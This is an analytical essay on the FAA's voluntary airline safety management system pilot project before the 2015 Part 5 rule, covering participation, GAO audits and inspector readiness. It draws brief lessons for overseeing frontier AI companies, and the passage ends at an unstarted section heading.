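# Voluntary safety management systems in US aviation before the Part 5 rule, and what they suggest for frontier AI

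## What a safety management system is and why the FAA began with volunteers

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation-wide set of processes for finding hazards, controlling the risks they pose, checking that the controls work, and training and informing staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, requires every Part 121 carrier to have one. Part 121 carriers are the scheduled airlines and the larger charter and cargo operators, about 90 companies in 2012. The FAA issued this requirement as Part 5 of the aviation regulations in January 2015 and gave the airlines until March 2018 to comply in full. Many had started long before. From 2007 the FAA ran a pilot project in which airlines could build an SMS voluntarily while their assigned inspectors learned how to oversee it.

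The main question about the voluntary years is whether they gave airlines and inspectors the competence that made the later mandate workable. The answer has some bearing on frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. Companies that develop these systems publish their own policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Anyone overseeing such a company has to judge its process for managing risk, and FAA inspectors had to learn to make similar judgements.

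### The four components

The FAA took its design for a safety management system (SMS) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for international aviation. *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders*, the FAA's 2010 proposed rule, divides an SMS into four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

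In the safety policy, an airline's top management commits to written safety objectives and names a single accountable executive. This executive has final authority over the safety of the airline's operations, including the power to allocate resources to safety controls. Three trade associations wanted a safety manager to be responsible for implementing the SMS instead. In the preamble to its final rule, *Safety Management Systems for Domestic, Flag, and Supplemental Operations Certificate Holders* (2015), the FAA kept the executive in charge but let airlines give the daily work to other managers.

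Under safety risk management, staff study a system, which the FAA defines as the people, equipment, software and procedures that directly deliver air transport. This includes crew training and fuelling but not payroll or advertising. Staff look for hazards in the system, estimate the risk each one poses, decide whether that risk is acceptable, and design a control if it is not. The FAA defines a hazard as a condition that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an aircraft accident. It had proposed a broader definition but narrowed it after airlines and manufacturers worried about having to track every conceivable danger.

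Safety assurance is monitoring through audits, incident investigations, confidential employee reporting, and regular checks on whether the controls still work. Safety promotion covers training and sharing safety information with the people who need it.

Safety risk management and safety assurance form a loop. An airline has to analyze the risks when it introduces a new system, changes an existing one or writes new operating procedures, so adding a route or replacing the dispatch software would count. It also has to do so whenever its safety assurance work finds a new hazard or a control that has stopped working. The assurance staff then monitor each control that comes out of the risk analysis.

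### One fault followed round the loop

In the 2015 preamble, the FAA gives the example of an airline whose internal audits show that its maintenance tracking program failed to identify required inspections, so mechanics did some late and missed others. The regulations require those inspections with or without an SMS, and a manager in a hurry might complete the overdue ones and stop there. The airline in the example also concludes that the tracking program itself is defective and needs re-engineering, which requires safety risk management.

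The FAA's example stops there, but its general requirements determine the next steps. Staff would first analyse the program and the work around it, including who enters the data, how an aircraft's records reach the program, and what the planners do with its output. If they found that an aircraft drops off the schedule when someone enters its records late, they would have identified a hazard. They would then assess the risk of the aircraft flying with an uninspected part and, if they judged it unacceptable, design a control, perhaps an alert for late entries and a weekly comparison of the schedule with the full list of required inspections.

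Auditors would then check whether inspections now happen on time and whether anyone does the weekly comparison, and a mechanic who saw people ignoring the new alert could report it in confidence. If overdue inspections appeared again, the control would have failed and the airline would have to return to the risk analysis. It must keep records of its assurance work for five years, and records of the risk analysis for as long as they remain relevant to its operation.

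FAA regulations already required every Part 121 carrier to run a continuing analysis and surveillance system for maintenance, and most carriers also had internal evaluation programmes. The FAA expected these to largely satisfy the SMS assurance requirements. The SMS added a duty to follow audit findings through to a documented judgement about risk and to report the results to a named executive.

The amount of paperwork varies with the airline's size. In 2012, a third of Part 121 carriers had ten or fewer aircraft and a tenth had more than 270. Large airlines in the pilot project typically set up a committee in each division, chaired by the division's most senior manager, and a corporate committee above them. The FAA suggested in 2010 that a whiteboard, pencil and paper might be enough for the smallest operators' risk analysis.

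The FAA reviewed accidents involving Part 121 carriers in fiscal years 2001 to 2010 and counted 123 whose causes an SMS could have mitigated, down from 172 in its 2010 proposal. The proposal described two cases at length, including Comair flight 5191, whose pilots took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, killing 49 people. The FAA argued that under an SMS, cockpit observations and employee reports would have exposed slack crew discipline, and a risk analysis would have led the airline to add a runway check to its checklists. This is plausible, but the FAA already had the accident report, whereas an airline in 2005 would have had to pick that hazard out of many others. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called such determinations complex and somewhat subjective in *Aviation Safety* (2014). The count supports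 the view that organisational failures lie behind many accidents, but it is much weaker evidence of how many an SMS would have prevented.

### What changes for the inspector

FAA inspectors traditionally check whether an airline complies with regulations. According to GAO, once the airline has an SMS, inspectors also evaluate whether it is using its risk management processes, by reading the SMS records and asking whether staff are identifying and mitigating hazards. They still check compliance and keep their enforcement powers.

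The new task is harder to do consistently, because deciding whether an airline was right to call a risk acceptable takes more judgement than checking for a missed inspection against a regulation. During the rulemaking, several trade groups told the FAA that inspectors would each end up defining an acceptable level of safety in their own way. The FAA answered that airlines should take the minimum standards in the existing regulations as the baseline. That sets a minimum, but it gives inspectors little help with hazards that no regulation mentions, which are the kind an SMS exists to catch.

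The FAA insisted that an SMS never replaces the ordinary rules, so an airline cannot skip a required inspection even if its own analysis shows a low risk. Some commenters worried that the FAA would use SMS to impose new requirements without the public notice and comment that US law requires for a regulation. The agency replied that each airline would choose its own controls, and that if every airline needed the same control for a hazard, the FAA would go through normal rulemaking.

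FAA inspectors already had some experience with this approach. In 1998 the agency had introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System, which directed inspections toward weaknesses in an airline's systems, starting with the ten largest carriers. By December 2006 it covered 46 Part 121 carriers, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had doubts about how well the system detected problems before they caused an accident.

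### What airlines already did voluntarily

GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2012) gives as a reason for moving to SMS that accidents had become rare. With fewer crashes to learn from, airlines and regulators needed information about the smaller events that come before a crash. Several voluntary programs already supplied it.

The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) is a reporting program for employees. A pilot who makes or sees a mistake can report it, even if it may involve a violation of the regulations. A committee of airline managers, FAA staff and representatives of any employees' union reviews each report, decides whether to accept it and works out a remedy. FAA officials on these committees assessed hazards jointly with the airline, which was a small part of what SMS oversight would involve. The FAA estimated in 2010 that about two-thirds of Part 121 carriers had at least one ASAP, though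 even the largest carriers did not cover all their employees.

Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data recorded on routine flights. Analysts look for steep banks, unstable approaches and other departures from normal flying, either on single flights or as patterns across a fleet. A programme needs suitable recorders, specialist staff and an agreement with the pilots on how the airline may use the data, and smaller carriers often could not afford one. The NTSB reported that 18 Part 121 carriers had an approved programme in November 2006. By the autumn of 2010, 41 of 90 had one, including 22 of the 30 carriers with more than 50 aircraft and 19 of the other 60.

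Airlines could also report their own violations to the FAA through its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA noted in 2015 that many were already doing so, and encouraged them to use the program for apparent violations found through an SMS. The approach is similar to an SMS, since the airline finds its own failure, corrects it and works to prevent a repeat.

In 2010, Congress asked the FAA to consider making ASAP and FOQA compulsory. The FAA declined, partly because of cost and partly because its regulations protected the information from public disclosure only if airlines and employees submitted it voluntarily. Requiring the programs would have ended that protection, and the industry expected employees to report less as a result. So the FAA required airlines to have an SMS, including some confidential channel for employee reports, and let them use ASAP and FOQA to meet the requirement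 if they chose.

### Why volunteers came first

ICAO adopted its SMS standard for airlines in March 2006. From 1 January 2009, member states were to require each operator to have a system that identified hazards, ensured remedial action, monitored the level of safety and aimed at continuous improvement. Canada had passed its own regulations in June 2005. The FAA had no SMS rule, but in June 2006 it published a non-binding advisory circular that explained how an airline might build an SMS.

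Domestic pressure came from the crash of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 on 14 October 2004. Its two pilots were moving an empty regional jet from Little Rock to Minneapolis when they decided to climb to 41,000 feet. The jet lost speed and stalled, both engines flamed out, and the pilots could not restart them. It crashed near Jefferson City, Missouri, killing both men. The NTSB named the pilots' unprofessional behaviour and poor airmanship among the probable causes, but it also examined what the airline could have known beforehand. A manager at another carrier with the same type of jet told investigators that recorder data from its aircraft showed frequent high bank angles and steep descents on repositioning flights. Pinnacle began reviewing such data for all its non-passenger flights only after the crash.

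Pinnacle had neither an ASAP nor a standard FOQA programme at the time. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that the pilots' union said it had pressed for both for more than a year, while the airline said it had asked the union's permission for FOQA in 2003 and heard nothing until after the public hearing in June 2005. On either account, the airline and the union had not reached the agreement that the voluntary scheme depended on. On 23 January 2007 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require all Part 121 operators to establish an SMS (recommendation A-07-10). It asked the FAA only to "strongly encourage and assist" regional airlines in adopting ASAP and FOQA.

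The FAA had already briefed the board on its plans on 14 December 2006. It intended to meet ICAO's deadline, and a rulemaking team had just held its first meeting. The FAA planned to start trials in late 2007 with a few airlines that had adopted SMS voluntarily, to gather data for further guidance and to support the rule. That timetable would have left little more than a year between the start of the trials and a mandate. Nothing in the plan suggests that the FAA saw voluntary adoption as a substitute for a mandate.

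The FAA did not issue the rule in time. On 15 December 2008, two weeks before the deadline, it filed a "difference" with ICAO, the notice by which a state declares that it does not yet meet a standard. The FAA explained that it had not formally begun rulemaking. ICAO gave the FAA more time and, as GAO found in 2012, set no new date. In its *Safety Management Systems Presentation*, the NTSB rated the FAA's response to an NTSB recommendation acceptable, though still open, because work on a rule was under way.

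The pilot project taught the FAA and the airlines how to build and oversee an SMS. It also let carriers show that they meant to meet the international standard while the US government did not require it. This had commercial value because a country that enforced the standard could make it difficult for a foreign airline without an SMS to operate there. Until Congress ordered a rule in 2010, participating airlines were following nonbinding guidance, with no date set for a requirement.

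## The airline pilot project, 2007 to 2014

The Flight Standards Service, the part of the FAA that oversees airlines, started the pilot project in 2007. Each airline that joined built its SMS in four levels: planning, reacting to known hazards, anticipating new ones, and continuous improvement. The FAA checked the airline's work along the way, but no regulation set a date for finishing any level. In August 2014, the Flight Standards Service replaced the project with the SMS Voluntary Program, which it based on Part 5.

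### The guidance airlines worked from

Participants at first followed the FAA's non-binding Advisory Circular 120-92, *Introduction to Safety Management Systems for Air Operators* (2006). It was for any operator that wanted an SMS, including pilot schools and corporate flight departments. In October 2006 the FAA also issued a notice on how its inspectors could help operators develop an SMS, according to Gilbert's *FAA Promotes Safety System Implementation*. The agency promoted SMS at industry meetings, including a safety summit for NASCAR racing teams.

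The FAA revised the circular on 12 August 2010, eleven days after Congress ordered it to write a rule. The new version, *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (Advisory Circular 120-92A), followed ICAO's framework, which divides the four components of an SMS into twelve elements. Safety risk management, for instance, has two elements: identifying hazards, and assessing and mitigating their risks. The circular listed the FAA's expectations, with one per numbered statement where possible, so that an auditor could check each separately. It left the method to the airline. The FAA regarded these expectations as the minimum for any operator that chose to build an SMS. Participation was voluntary, but the shared minimum let the FAA measure very different airlines against one standard.

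### Level one: finding the gaps

An airline's top management first had to commit the resources for a full SMS throughout the company. Staff then carried out a gap analysis, recording which parts of the framework the airline already performed so that it would not build them again. The FAA did not expect airlines to duplicate their existing audit and reporting programmes or rearrange them to match the circular.

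The exercise was still large. In the 2010 circular, the FAA suggested that an operator divide its work into seven functions: flight operations, dispatch, maintenance and inspection, cabin safety, ground handling, cargo handling and training. An airline that compared each function with all twelve elements would make 84 comparisons, and the FAA had divided many of the elements into separate processes.

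In its proposed rule, *Safety Management Systems for Part 121 Certificate Holders* (Federal Register, 2010), the FAA reported that airlines in the project were finding missing processes and management controls, outdated or incomplete documents, and unclear boundaries between departments. The FAA gave no count or examples of these faults, so it is hard to say how serious they were. But a department auditing only its own work would tend to miss unclear boundaries with other departments.

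The airline then wrote an implementation plan for closing the gaps, with dates and the people responsible. Plans typically scheduled a complete SMS within three years, and no participant told the FAA that it needed longer. Once the FAA validated the plan, the airline could leave level one. As of January 2012, airlines had taken about a year on average to complete a plan and get it approved.

### Levels two to four at a hypothetical airline

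The FAA's rulemaking documents describe participants mostly by size and don't follow any one of them through the levels, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a regional carrier with 40 jets joins the project. Its director of safety runs the gap analysis, as medium-sized airlines in the project often gave the supporting work to the person in that job. She finds that pilots can report hazards through an ASAP, but the ground crews who fuel, load and tow the aircraft have no confidential channel. The ground handling manual still describes an aircraft type that the airline has sold. Under the implementation plan, the head of ground operations has nine months to fix both problems.

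At level two, which the FAA called reactive, an airline set up basic risk management and assurance. According to GAO, this meant having ways to collect and analyse safety information and a system for tracking risk controls and corrective actions. Once ground crews at the hypothetical airline can report hazards, several describe times when a tug almost hit the wing of a parked jet. The safety staff rate the hazard on a risk matrix, a grid with the likelihood of an accident along one side and its severity along the other. The FAA recommended such a matrix but advised each operator to develop its own, and allowed different limits for short-term and long-term operations. The staff judge the risk unacceptable because a pilot might take off with unnoticed damage. As a control, the airline has an employee walk beside the wing whenever a tug moves a jet.

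Before using a control, an operator was supposed to check whether it would work and whether it would introduce a new hazard, which the FAA called substitute risk. For example, the person walking beside the wing might pass too close to the running engine of a jet at the next gate. So the airline paints a safe route on the ground, and the director of safety records who will check that people use it.

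By level three the airline had to apply the same analysis to new systems, new procedures and planned changes before anything went wrong. The hypothetical airline decides to buy a larger jet. Managers from flight operations, maintenance and ground handling study the change together and find that the wider wings make the painted route useless and leave too little clearance at two gates. They can move the route and reassign the gates before the jet arrives. To complete level three, an airline had to have every required component of its SMS documented, demonstrated and in operation.

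At level four, an airline had to show that its processes were effective. The director of safety might bring the FAA a year of towing reports, the results of spot checks on whether anyone walked beside the wing, and an example of a control the airline had changed after near misses continued. Level four had no end point, because the FAA wanted an airline to keep improving its SMS for as long as the company existed.

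The first operator to reach level four was Metro Aviation, an air ambulance company, according to AIN's *Metro Aviation Achieves FAA's Fully-compliant SMS* (2022). NetJets, which sells shares in business jets, was the first company of its type to reach level three, according to Aviation Week's *NetJets Reaches Level III Of FAA’s SMS Pilot Program*.

In March 2010, the industry committee that advised the FAA on the rule recommended that companies also work in stages under the mandate. Each would begin with an implementation plan, then build its risk management processes, and leave the predictive parts of safety assurance until later.

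### Who validated the work, and who helped

The FAA's 2015 notice to its staff, *Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, describes the plans and components of airlines that had left level one as "validated by the FAA" but does not identify the office that validated them. GAO found that Flight Standards officials worked with each airline to determine its level. Two groups in Flight Standards took part in the project. Each airline's certificate management team consisted of the inspectors assigned to it, many of whom saw the implementation plans. The SMS Program Office was a national office responsible for SMS policy, training and consistent standards. Under Part 5, the FAA had the Program Office review each plan before the certificate management team approved it. The pilot project may have worked in much the same way, but the notice does not describe how the two groups divided the work at that time.

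The Program Office also managed a support team that, by 2015, was briefing and advising both airlines and inspectors. The FAA was therefore both helping airlines build their systems and judging the results. This arrangement made sense for a learning exercise, because an airline could show an inspector an unfinished plan without much fear of the consequences. But it makes a validated level weaker evidence than a pass from an independent auditor.

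The FAA also spread what participants learned through focus groups, a web page on SMS and a monthly newsletter. The newsletter gave each participant's level, which may have put some pressure on slower companies. InfoShare, the agency's most important forum with the industry, began to spend more time on SMS. When GAO interviewed 20 participating organisations in 2013 and 2014, 14 were pleased with how the FAA had worked and communicated with them. Six thought the FAA could do more, and three wanted it to encourage companies to share their lessons through the existing forums.

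The most widely used form of help was the Web-Based Application Tool (WBAT), software that the FAA paid for and airlines used free of charge. It began as a system for ASAP and incident reports, and the FAA extended it to audits, investigations and risk analysis. One module took an airline through the gap analysis and the implementation plan and stored the results. Airlines owned their data but could let the FAA read drafts online and comment on them, which the agency said made review and approval much faster. According to the FAA, about 64 Part 121 carriers used WBAT, and 55 of them used it to build their SMS in the pilot project. That is more than 70% of participants, whether measured against the 72 airlines in the project in January 2012 or the 77 in March 2014. Smaller carriers had the most to gain, since large ones could develop or buy their own software and had specialist staff to run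 it.

### How many airlines joined, and when

In 2006 the FAA had intended to start with a few airlines. The FAA and GAO later gave counts for three dates.

| Date | Airlines in the project | Part 121 carriers | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2010 | 26 | 90 | No figure |
| January 2012 | 72 | About 90 | 17 validated implementation plans |
| March 2014 | 77 | 83 | 58 at level one or two, 10 at level three, 9 at level four |

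Congress ordered the rule on 1 August 2010 and gave the FAA until 30 July 2012 to issue it. The count of 26 airlines dates from three months after the statute, and the FAA did not say how many of them had joined earlier. So at most 26 of the 90 carriers, or 29 per cent, volunteered while a US mandate was still only a plan. Participation rose by 46 over the next 14 months. Nearly two-thirds of the airlines in the project in January 2012 had therefore joined after Congress decided that all of them would need an SMS.

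Even the early volunteers had good reason to expect a rule. ICAO had adopted its standard in 2006, and in July 2009 the FAA published an advance notice asking for the industry's views on a possible requirement. Seven Part 121 airlines responded, and each reported having an SMS or a system with some of its components. So a few carriers had begun work on an SMS before the statute, though the FAA did not say whether all seven belonged to the pilot project.

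The statute may not explain the whole rise. The revised circular came out in the same month, WBAT made joining cheaper, and word may have spread among airlines. However, repair stations could join the same pilot project but had no upcoming rule to prepare for, and fewer than one in a hundred were building an SMS in 2014. The comparison is rough, because many repair stations are small businesses with less reason to want an SMS. Still, it supports the view that most airlines joined to prepare for a requirement they knew was coming. The 77 participants of 2014 are therefore poor evidence of how many airlines would have built an SMS if Congress had not acted.

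### How far they got

By January 2012, more than four years after the project began, the FAA had validated plans from only 17 of the 72 airlines. The other 55 were still at level one. In March 2014, ten months before the final rule, three-quarters of participants were at level one or two.

GAO did not explain whether an airline "at" level three had completed that level or was still working on it. An airline that had completed level three had all the required components in operation. If the ten airlines at level three had completed it, 19 of the 83 carriers (23 per cent) had a complete SMS by the FAA's measure. If they were still working on it, only the nine at level four (11 per cent) had one.

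Airlines that joined late account for some of this. An airline that joined in 2011, spent a year on its plan and then took the three years that plans typically allowed would not have finished until 2015. The airlines with early plans may well have kept to their schedules. The FAA had validated 17 plans by January 2012, and a little over two years later 19 airlines had reached level three or four. If these were largely the same airlines, they had gone from a plan to something close to a working SMS reasonably quickly.

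Waiting for the rule probably slowed others. The FAA missed its July 2012 deadline and, according to GAO, the publication date kept moving as the rule went through departmental review. Two of the organisations GAO interviewed did not want to go further until they had seen the final requirements, because they might have had to redo the work. Four thought the delays had harmed their progress. These were a minority of the 20, and not all of them were airlines. But their reasoning would apply to any company that knows a rule is coming but not what it will contain. Such a company can safely appoint people, study its own gaps and write a plan. Building the whole system is riskier, since the final rule may require something different.

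The FAA took a more favourable view of the early levels. When it issued the final rule, it argued that airlines could meet the deadlines for implementation plans because project participants had needed only about a year to complete a plan and get it approved. It also expected to review the plans without long delays, since many certificate management teams had already seen plans from the project. This argument is limited but convincing. By the end of level one, an airline had committed managers, a list of what it lacked and people responsible for closing the gaps. A company starting from nothing in 2015 would have needed months to reach that point.

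A plan is weak evidence that an airline can manage risk. Level one did not require anyone to decide whether a hazard was acceptable or to detect a failed control. Airlines first did this at level two, for problems that had already appeared, and did not have to do it for planned changes until level three. GAO reported levels one and two together, so it is unclear how many of the 58 airlines at those levels had begun to manage hazards. The pilot project prepared most airlines to meet the mandate's first deadline, for submitting a plan, but gave far fewer of them practice in running the system they would need by 2018.

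### What participants gained and what it cost them

Six of the seven airlines that answered the FAA's 2009 notice reported good results from their SMS. They said they were better at catching deviations from regulations and company policies before these led to an accident or serious incident, and they believed this had improved both safety and compliance. One commenter claimed some success in "reducing risk, decreasing operating costs, and managing safety through a structured process". The FAA added in the final rule that smaller carriers building an SMS had reported benefits similar to those of larger ones.

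In its comments on the proposed rule, Delta Air Lines said it was assessing its vendors and contractors through the safety assurance part of its SMS, documenting and tracking the findings and dealing with them according to risk. Airlines contract out a good deal of safety-critical work, so this was a substantial extension of the system, and one the FAA did not require.

These favourable accounts come from companies that chose to build an SMS and to write to their regulator about it. The FAA did not publish before-and-after figures with them, and none of the seven airlines could have shown an effect on accidents, because any single carrier already had too few to measure a change. The claim about finding compliance problems earlier is easier to believe, since more auditing and reporting should have that effect.

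In 2013 and 2014, GAO interviewed five airlines, five airports, five repair stations and five design and manufacturing firms that had taken part in FAA pilot projects. The sample was not statistical, and because only five of the 20 were airlines, the totals describe pilot project participants in general better than they describe airlines. Only five of the 20 had worked out what their SMS cost. Three said they had not because the costs were spread across the organisation, and one had not tried to separate SMS costs from the other uses of its new computer systems. Fourteen had spent money on training employees, ten on record-keeping, ten on computer systems and seven on hiring.

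For the final rule, the FAA estimated that an SMS would cost small businesses with 10 to 47 aircraft an average of $206,400 a year over the first three years, and those with nine or fewer $164,500 a year. These estimates covered running the SMS but not fixing the hazards it uncovered. Almost all the small carriers reported their revenues, and the estimated cost was less than two per cent of revenue for each one that did. The hypothetical airline with 40 jets would have had to pay for one or two more staff, some software and a training course, plus an unknown amount for new procedures and equipment.

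Four of the 20 organisations struggled to find time and money for training or could not find courses suited to their part of the industry. Two suggested that the FAA open its internal courses to their staff, so that both sides would learn the same definitions. Sixteen worried about sharing and protecting safety data. In 2012 Congress had limited the release of information that companies voluntarily gave the FAA in developing an SMS, but the protection did not extend to lawsuits.

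Ten of the 20 organisations named safety risk management as the hardest of the four components to put in place, more than named any other. The analysis took time, and some organisations feared it would keep staff from their other duties. Several found certain risks hard to identify, including those that came from changes elsewhere in the industry. One hoped the final rule would not require it to document every hazard it found and dealt with, because it doubted that the paperwork improved safety.

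## What FAA inspectors had learned by the eve of the rule

In the preamble to the final rule, the FAA described the pilot project as a way for both the agency and the airlines to gain experience with SMS. Inspectors would soon need that experience, because Part 5 made each airline's certificate management team responsible for approving the airline's implementation plan and then checking that its SMS met the regulation.

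Two of the three things an inspector could gain from the voluntary years were knowledge of the concepts and experience helping an airline build an SMS. An inspector who knew the concepts could explain what a hazard is and read a risk matrix. One who had helped an airline had gone through its gap analysis with the director of safety and knew, for example, why the plan gave ground operations nine months to fix a manual.

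The third ability, judging a weak SMS, is harder to acquire. Suppose the hypothetical airline with 40 jets rates the risk of tugs hitting parked aircraft as acceptable because an employee walks beside the wing. The airline stopped doing spot checks in the spring to confirm that someone does, but every form is complete. The inspector has to notice that the checks have stopped, conclude that the rating is no longer justified, and defend that conclusion to managers whose records are all in order.

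A course can teach inspectors the concepts, and the pilot project let them practise helping airlines with SMS. They got less practice judging an SMS, because few airlines had a complete one before the rule.

### GAO's audit of 2012

In an audit that ended in September 2012, GAO examined how the FAA was introducing SMS into its own work. GAO took ten practices for carrying out large organisational changes from earlier reports and rated the FAA on each. Two analysts made the initial ratings, and their managers reviewed them. GAO rated a practice as addressed if the FAA had put it in place, partially addressed if the FAA had made some progress, and not addressed if it had made little or none.

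| Rating | Practices |
|---|---|
| Addressed (5) | Support from top leaders; a clear mission; a dedicated implementation team; use of leading practices; troubleshooting |
| Partially addressed (3) | A project plan; consulting employees; providing expertise and technology |
| Not addressed (2) | Including SMS in employees' performance reviews; measuring results |

The FAA did best on things that senior managers could arrange among themselves. Its agency-wide project plan was a single page of milestones. The agency had no communications plan, so each branch's SMS manager passed information to that branch's staff. The air traffic branch, which had finished its SMS in 2010, told GAO that its staff had at first interpreted the guidance differently because the requirements for communicating about SMS were unclear. The FAA did not require performance plans to include SMS tasks. It had not yet chosen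 measures of whether SMS was improving safety, but expected to do so in October 2014.

These ratings cover the FAA's internal adoption of SMS, so they are only indirect evidence about the inspectors who oversaw airlines. But GAO noted in footnotes that the FAA also had no dedicated team coordinating its work on SMS across the industry and no agency-wide plan for tracking its oversight of that work.

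FAA officials told GAO that SMS would require some skills that the agency's employees lacked, and that training existing staff might not always fill the gap. Most of the skills they mentioned were analytical, such as building complex models and searching safety data for hazards. The FAA's own implementation plan recommended that each branch analyse its staffing needs, but by 2012 none had done so. The agency had not assessed its workforce as a whole either, although it had been asking airlines since 2007 to begin SMS with a gap analysis. Outside experts also questioned whether the FAA had the inspectors to oversee individual airlines' systems.

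One of GAO's five recommendations was for a workforce analysis. The FAA then surveyed the skills of employees who analysed safety risks and data, found gaps, and proposed a detailed study of what those jobs required. In 2016, a year after the rule took effect, GAO confirmed this, closed the recommendation as implemented, and concluded that the FAA now knew whether its staff had the skills for SMS. That conclusion seems too broad, because GAO described a survey of analysts and did not mention the inspectors assigned to airlines.

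The FAA's response to the recommendation on performance reviews was weaker still. It added SMS to the organisation-wide goals that feed into employees' evaluations. GAO accepted this but noted that the link was indirect and not tied to particular tasks. The FAA met its goal for fiscal year 2014 when staff showed that they had used a risk-based approach on one safety issue. An inspector could therefore be reviewed without anyone assessing how well he or she had examined an airline's SMS.

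### GAO's audit of 2014

GAO's next audit, conducted between May 2013 and June 2014, examined the FAA's readiness to oversee the industry. It used the same non-statistical sample of 20 pilot project participants, five of them airlines. GAO chose the participants for variety in size, progress and type of business. It asked them all the same structured questions and had them rate five commonly cited difficulties on a scale from "not a challenge" to "a very great challenge".

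The five airlines were Miami Air, SkyWest, Southwest, United and the cargo carrier UPS. Miami Air and United were among the nine airlines that had reached level four, so the group was more experienced than pilot project participants in general. It is unclear how many of the worries about inspectors came from these five.

By November 2013, over a year before the rule, more than 2,700 of about 3,900 Flight Standards inspectors, or roughly 70 per cent, had completed initial SMS training. A Flight Standards official told GAO that not every inspector had to take the training, because some did not oversee airlines. The share among airline inspectors may therefore have been higher, but GAO did not report it separately. These figures are the best evidence that inspectors knew the concepts, though GAO did not report what the course covered in detail or whether inspectors had to pass a test.

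Flight Standards had no guidance on how inspectors should oversee an airline's implementation of SMS, so its training could not include any. It was also still developing an SMS-based oversight system for airlines. During the rulemaking, several companies and trade groups had criticised the FAA's draft order for inspectors as too prescriptive and too academic. FAA officials told GAO that they would finish the rule before dealing with oversight.

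The industry committee that advised on the rule had recommended that the FAA have its planning, guidance and training ready before SMS implementation began. GAO also pointed out that the 77 airlines already building an SMS might soon ask their inspectors what they needed to change. Inspectors would have had trouble answering without guidance. The FAA did have some reason to wait, since guidance written for a draft rule might need rewriting.

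Seventeen of the 20 organisations said uncertainty about the FAA's oversight plans was a challenge, and 12 of them called it a great or very great one. Nine doubted that inspectors would be ready, mainly because of a lack of training, and three trade groups told GAO the same. Six organisations, which were either smaller or held several certificates under different parts of the FAA, feared that inspectors would interpret the requirements inconsistently. One company with facilities in several FAA districts expected inspectors in each to interpret the rules differently.

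The fear of inconsistency had a basis, since GAO called inconsistent interpretation of regulations a long-standing problem at the FAA in 2010. The FAA formed a committee on the problem in 2012 and received six recommendations. In July 2013 it produced a preliminary plan, but according to GAO, the plan gave no date for the detailed plan that was supposed to follow.

The interviews are weaker evidence of inspectors' ability. No inspector had yet ruled on any of the 20 organisations' SMS under Part 5, so the organisations were predicting how that would go. Their predictions still deserve some weight because they had dealt with the FAA during the pilot projects. Most were also pleased with how the FAA had worked with them. Their predictions and their satisfaction are consistent if inspectors and programme staff were helpful during the projects but had not yet had to judge anyone.

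The inspector general of the Department of Transportation (DOT) independently audits the department, including the FAA. The inspector general's report *FAA and Industry Are Advancing the Airline Safety Act* (2013) describes a regional airline that wanted to help its first officers earn a more advanced pilot certificate, which a forthcoming rule would require. The local FAA office approved the airline's programme, but the FAA withdrew the approval one day before the programme was due to start because it had not issued national guidance on such programmes. Almost 11 months later, the airline's principal inspector approved the same programme. This is a single case and did not involve SMS, but it shows that a lack of national guidance could undo a local inspector's decision.

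GAO recommended that the FAA develop a plan for overseeing the industry's SMS work, including guidance and training for the relevant inspectors by the time it published each final rule.

### How the FAA answered

Six companies and trade groups had raised the same doubts in their comments on the proposed rule, questioning whether the FAA could handle about 90 implementation plans at once and review them consistently. The FAA replied that many certificate management teams had already seen such plans.

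The FAA counted 24 airlines in the project that had submitted a plan, about a quarter of the 90 carriers. The number was probably higher by 2015, because the FAA's figure for validated plans dated from January 2012 and airlines that joined later had had time to finish theirs. The word "many" was therefore fair, and the answer largely addresses the worry about a backlog of plans. It doesn't address GAO's concern about overseeing an SMS once it was running.

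Some evidence suggests that FAA staff had done more than read plans. Flight Standards officials told GAO in 2012 that they had helped airlines understand when they needed formal risk management documents and how to adapt the process for small day-to-day changes. Inspectors learn to give that kind of advice by working through real cases with an airline. But GAO did not report how much of the help came from the teams assigned to each airline and how much from national staff. In 2014, GAO wrote only that some of the inspectors who would oversee SMS had taken part in the pilot projects, and neither GAO nor the FAA gave a number.

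Airline inspectors had related experience through the Air Transportation Oversight System, which the FAA was using for all Part 121 carriers by 2012. According to GAO's testimony that April, inspectors could shift their inspections as an airline's operations changed. This gave them practice in thinking about risk as well as compliance. But they were analyzing the airline themselves. Under Part 5, they would also have to assess an analysis by the airline's staff, who knew the operation better than they did and would defend their conclusions.

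In the preamble to the January 2015 rule, the FAA wrote that it had begun training airline inspectors in the principles of SMS. It was still designing further training to improve their ability to assess whether an airline's SMS complied with Part 5. In the meantime, inspectors could consult experts in the SMS Program Office, and an airline that disagreed with a decision could appeal through an existing FAA procedure.

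GAO later closed its 2014 recommendation as implemented. It accepted that the FAA had trained inspectors during the voluntary programme, giving theoretical and practical courses to representatives of certificate management teams and to inspectors of the largest airlines. It also noted that the FAA had issued guidance on approving and overseeing an airline's SMS shortly after the final rule. GAO had asked for the guidance by the date of publication, but the short delay probably did little harm, since airlines had until September 2015 to submit their plans.

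GAO's closure of the recommendation shows that the FAA supplied courses and documents, but GAO did not report testing whether inspectors could use them. GAO specifically mentioned the largest airlines, which leaves some doubt about the inspectors of small carriers, many of which had the least experience with SMS. The recommendation had also covered airports, repair stations and manufacturers, for which GAO relied on the FAA's assurance that more guidance and training would follow.

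There is good evidence that most inspectors had encountered SMS concepts, and fair evidence that many airline inspection teams had helped with an SMS plan or at least read one. There is almost no evidence that they could judge a weak SMS. Neither GAO's two audits nor the FAA's preamble to the rule describes an inspector finding that an airline's SMS looked sound on paper but failed in practice. Inspectors may have found such cases and dealt with them informally, as one would expect in a voluntary project. If so, the FAA missed a chance to show other inspectors what a weak system looks like.

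### Southwest Airlines and the risk of partnership

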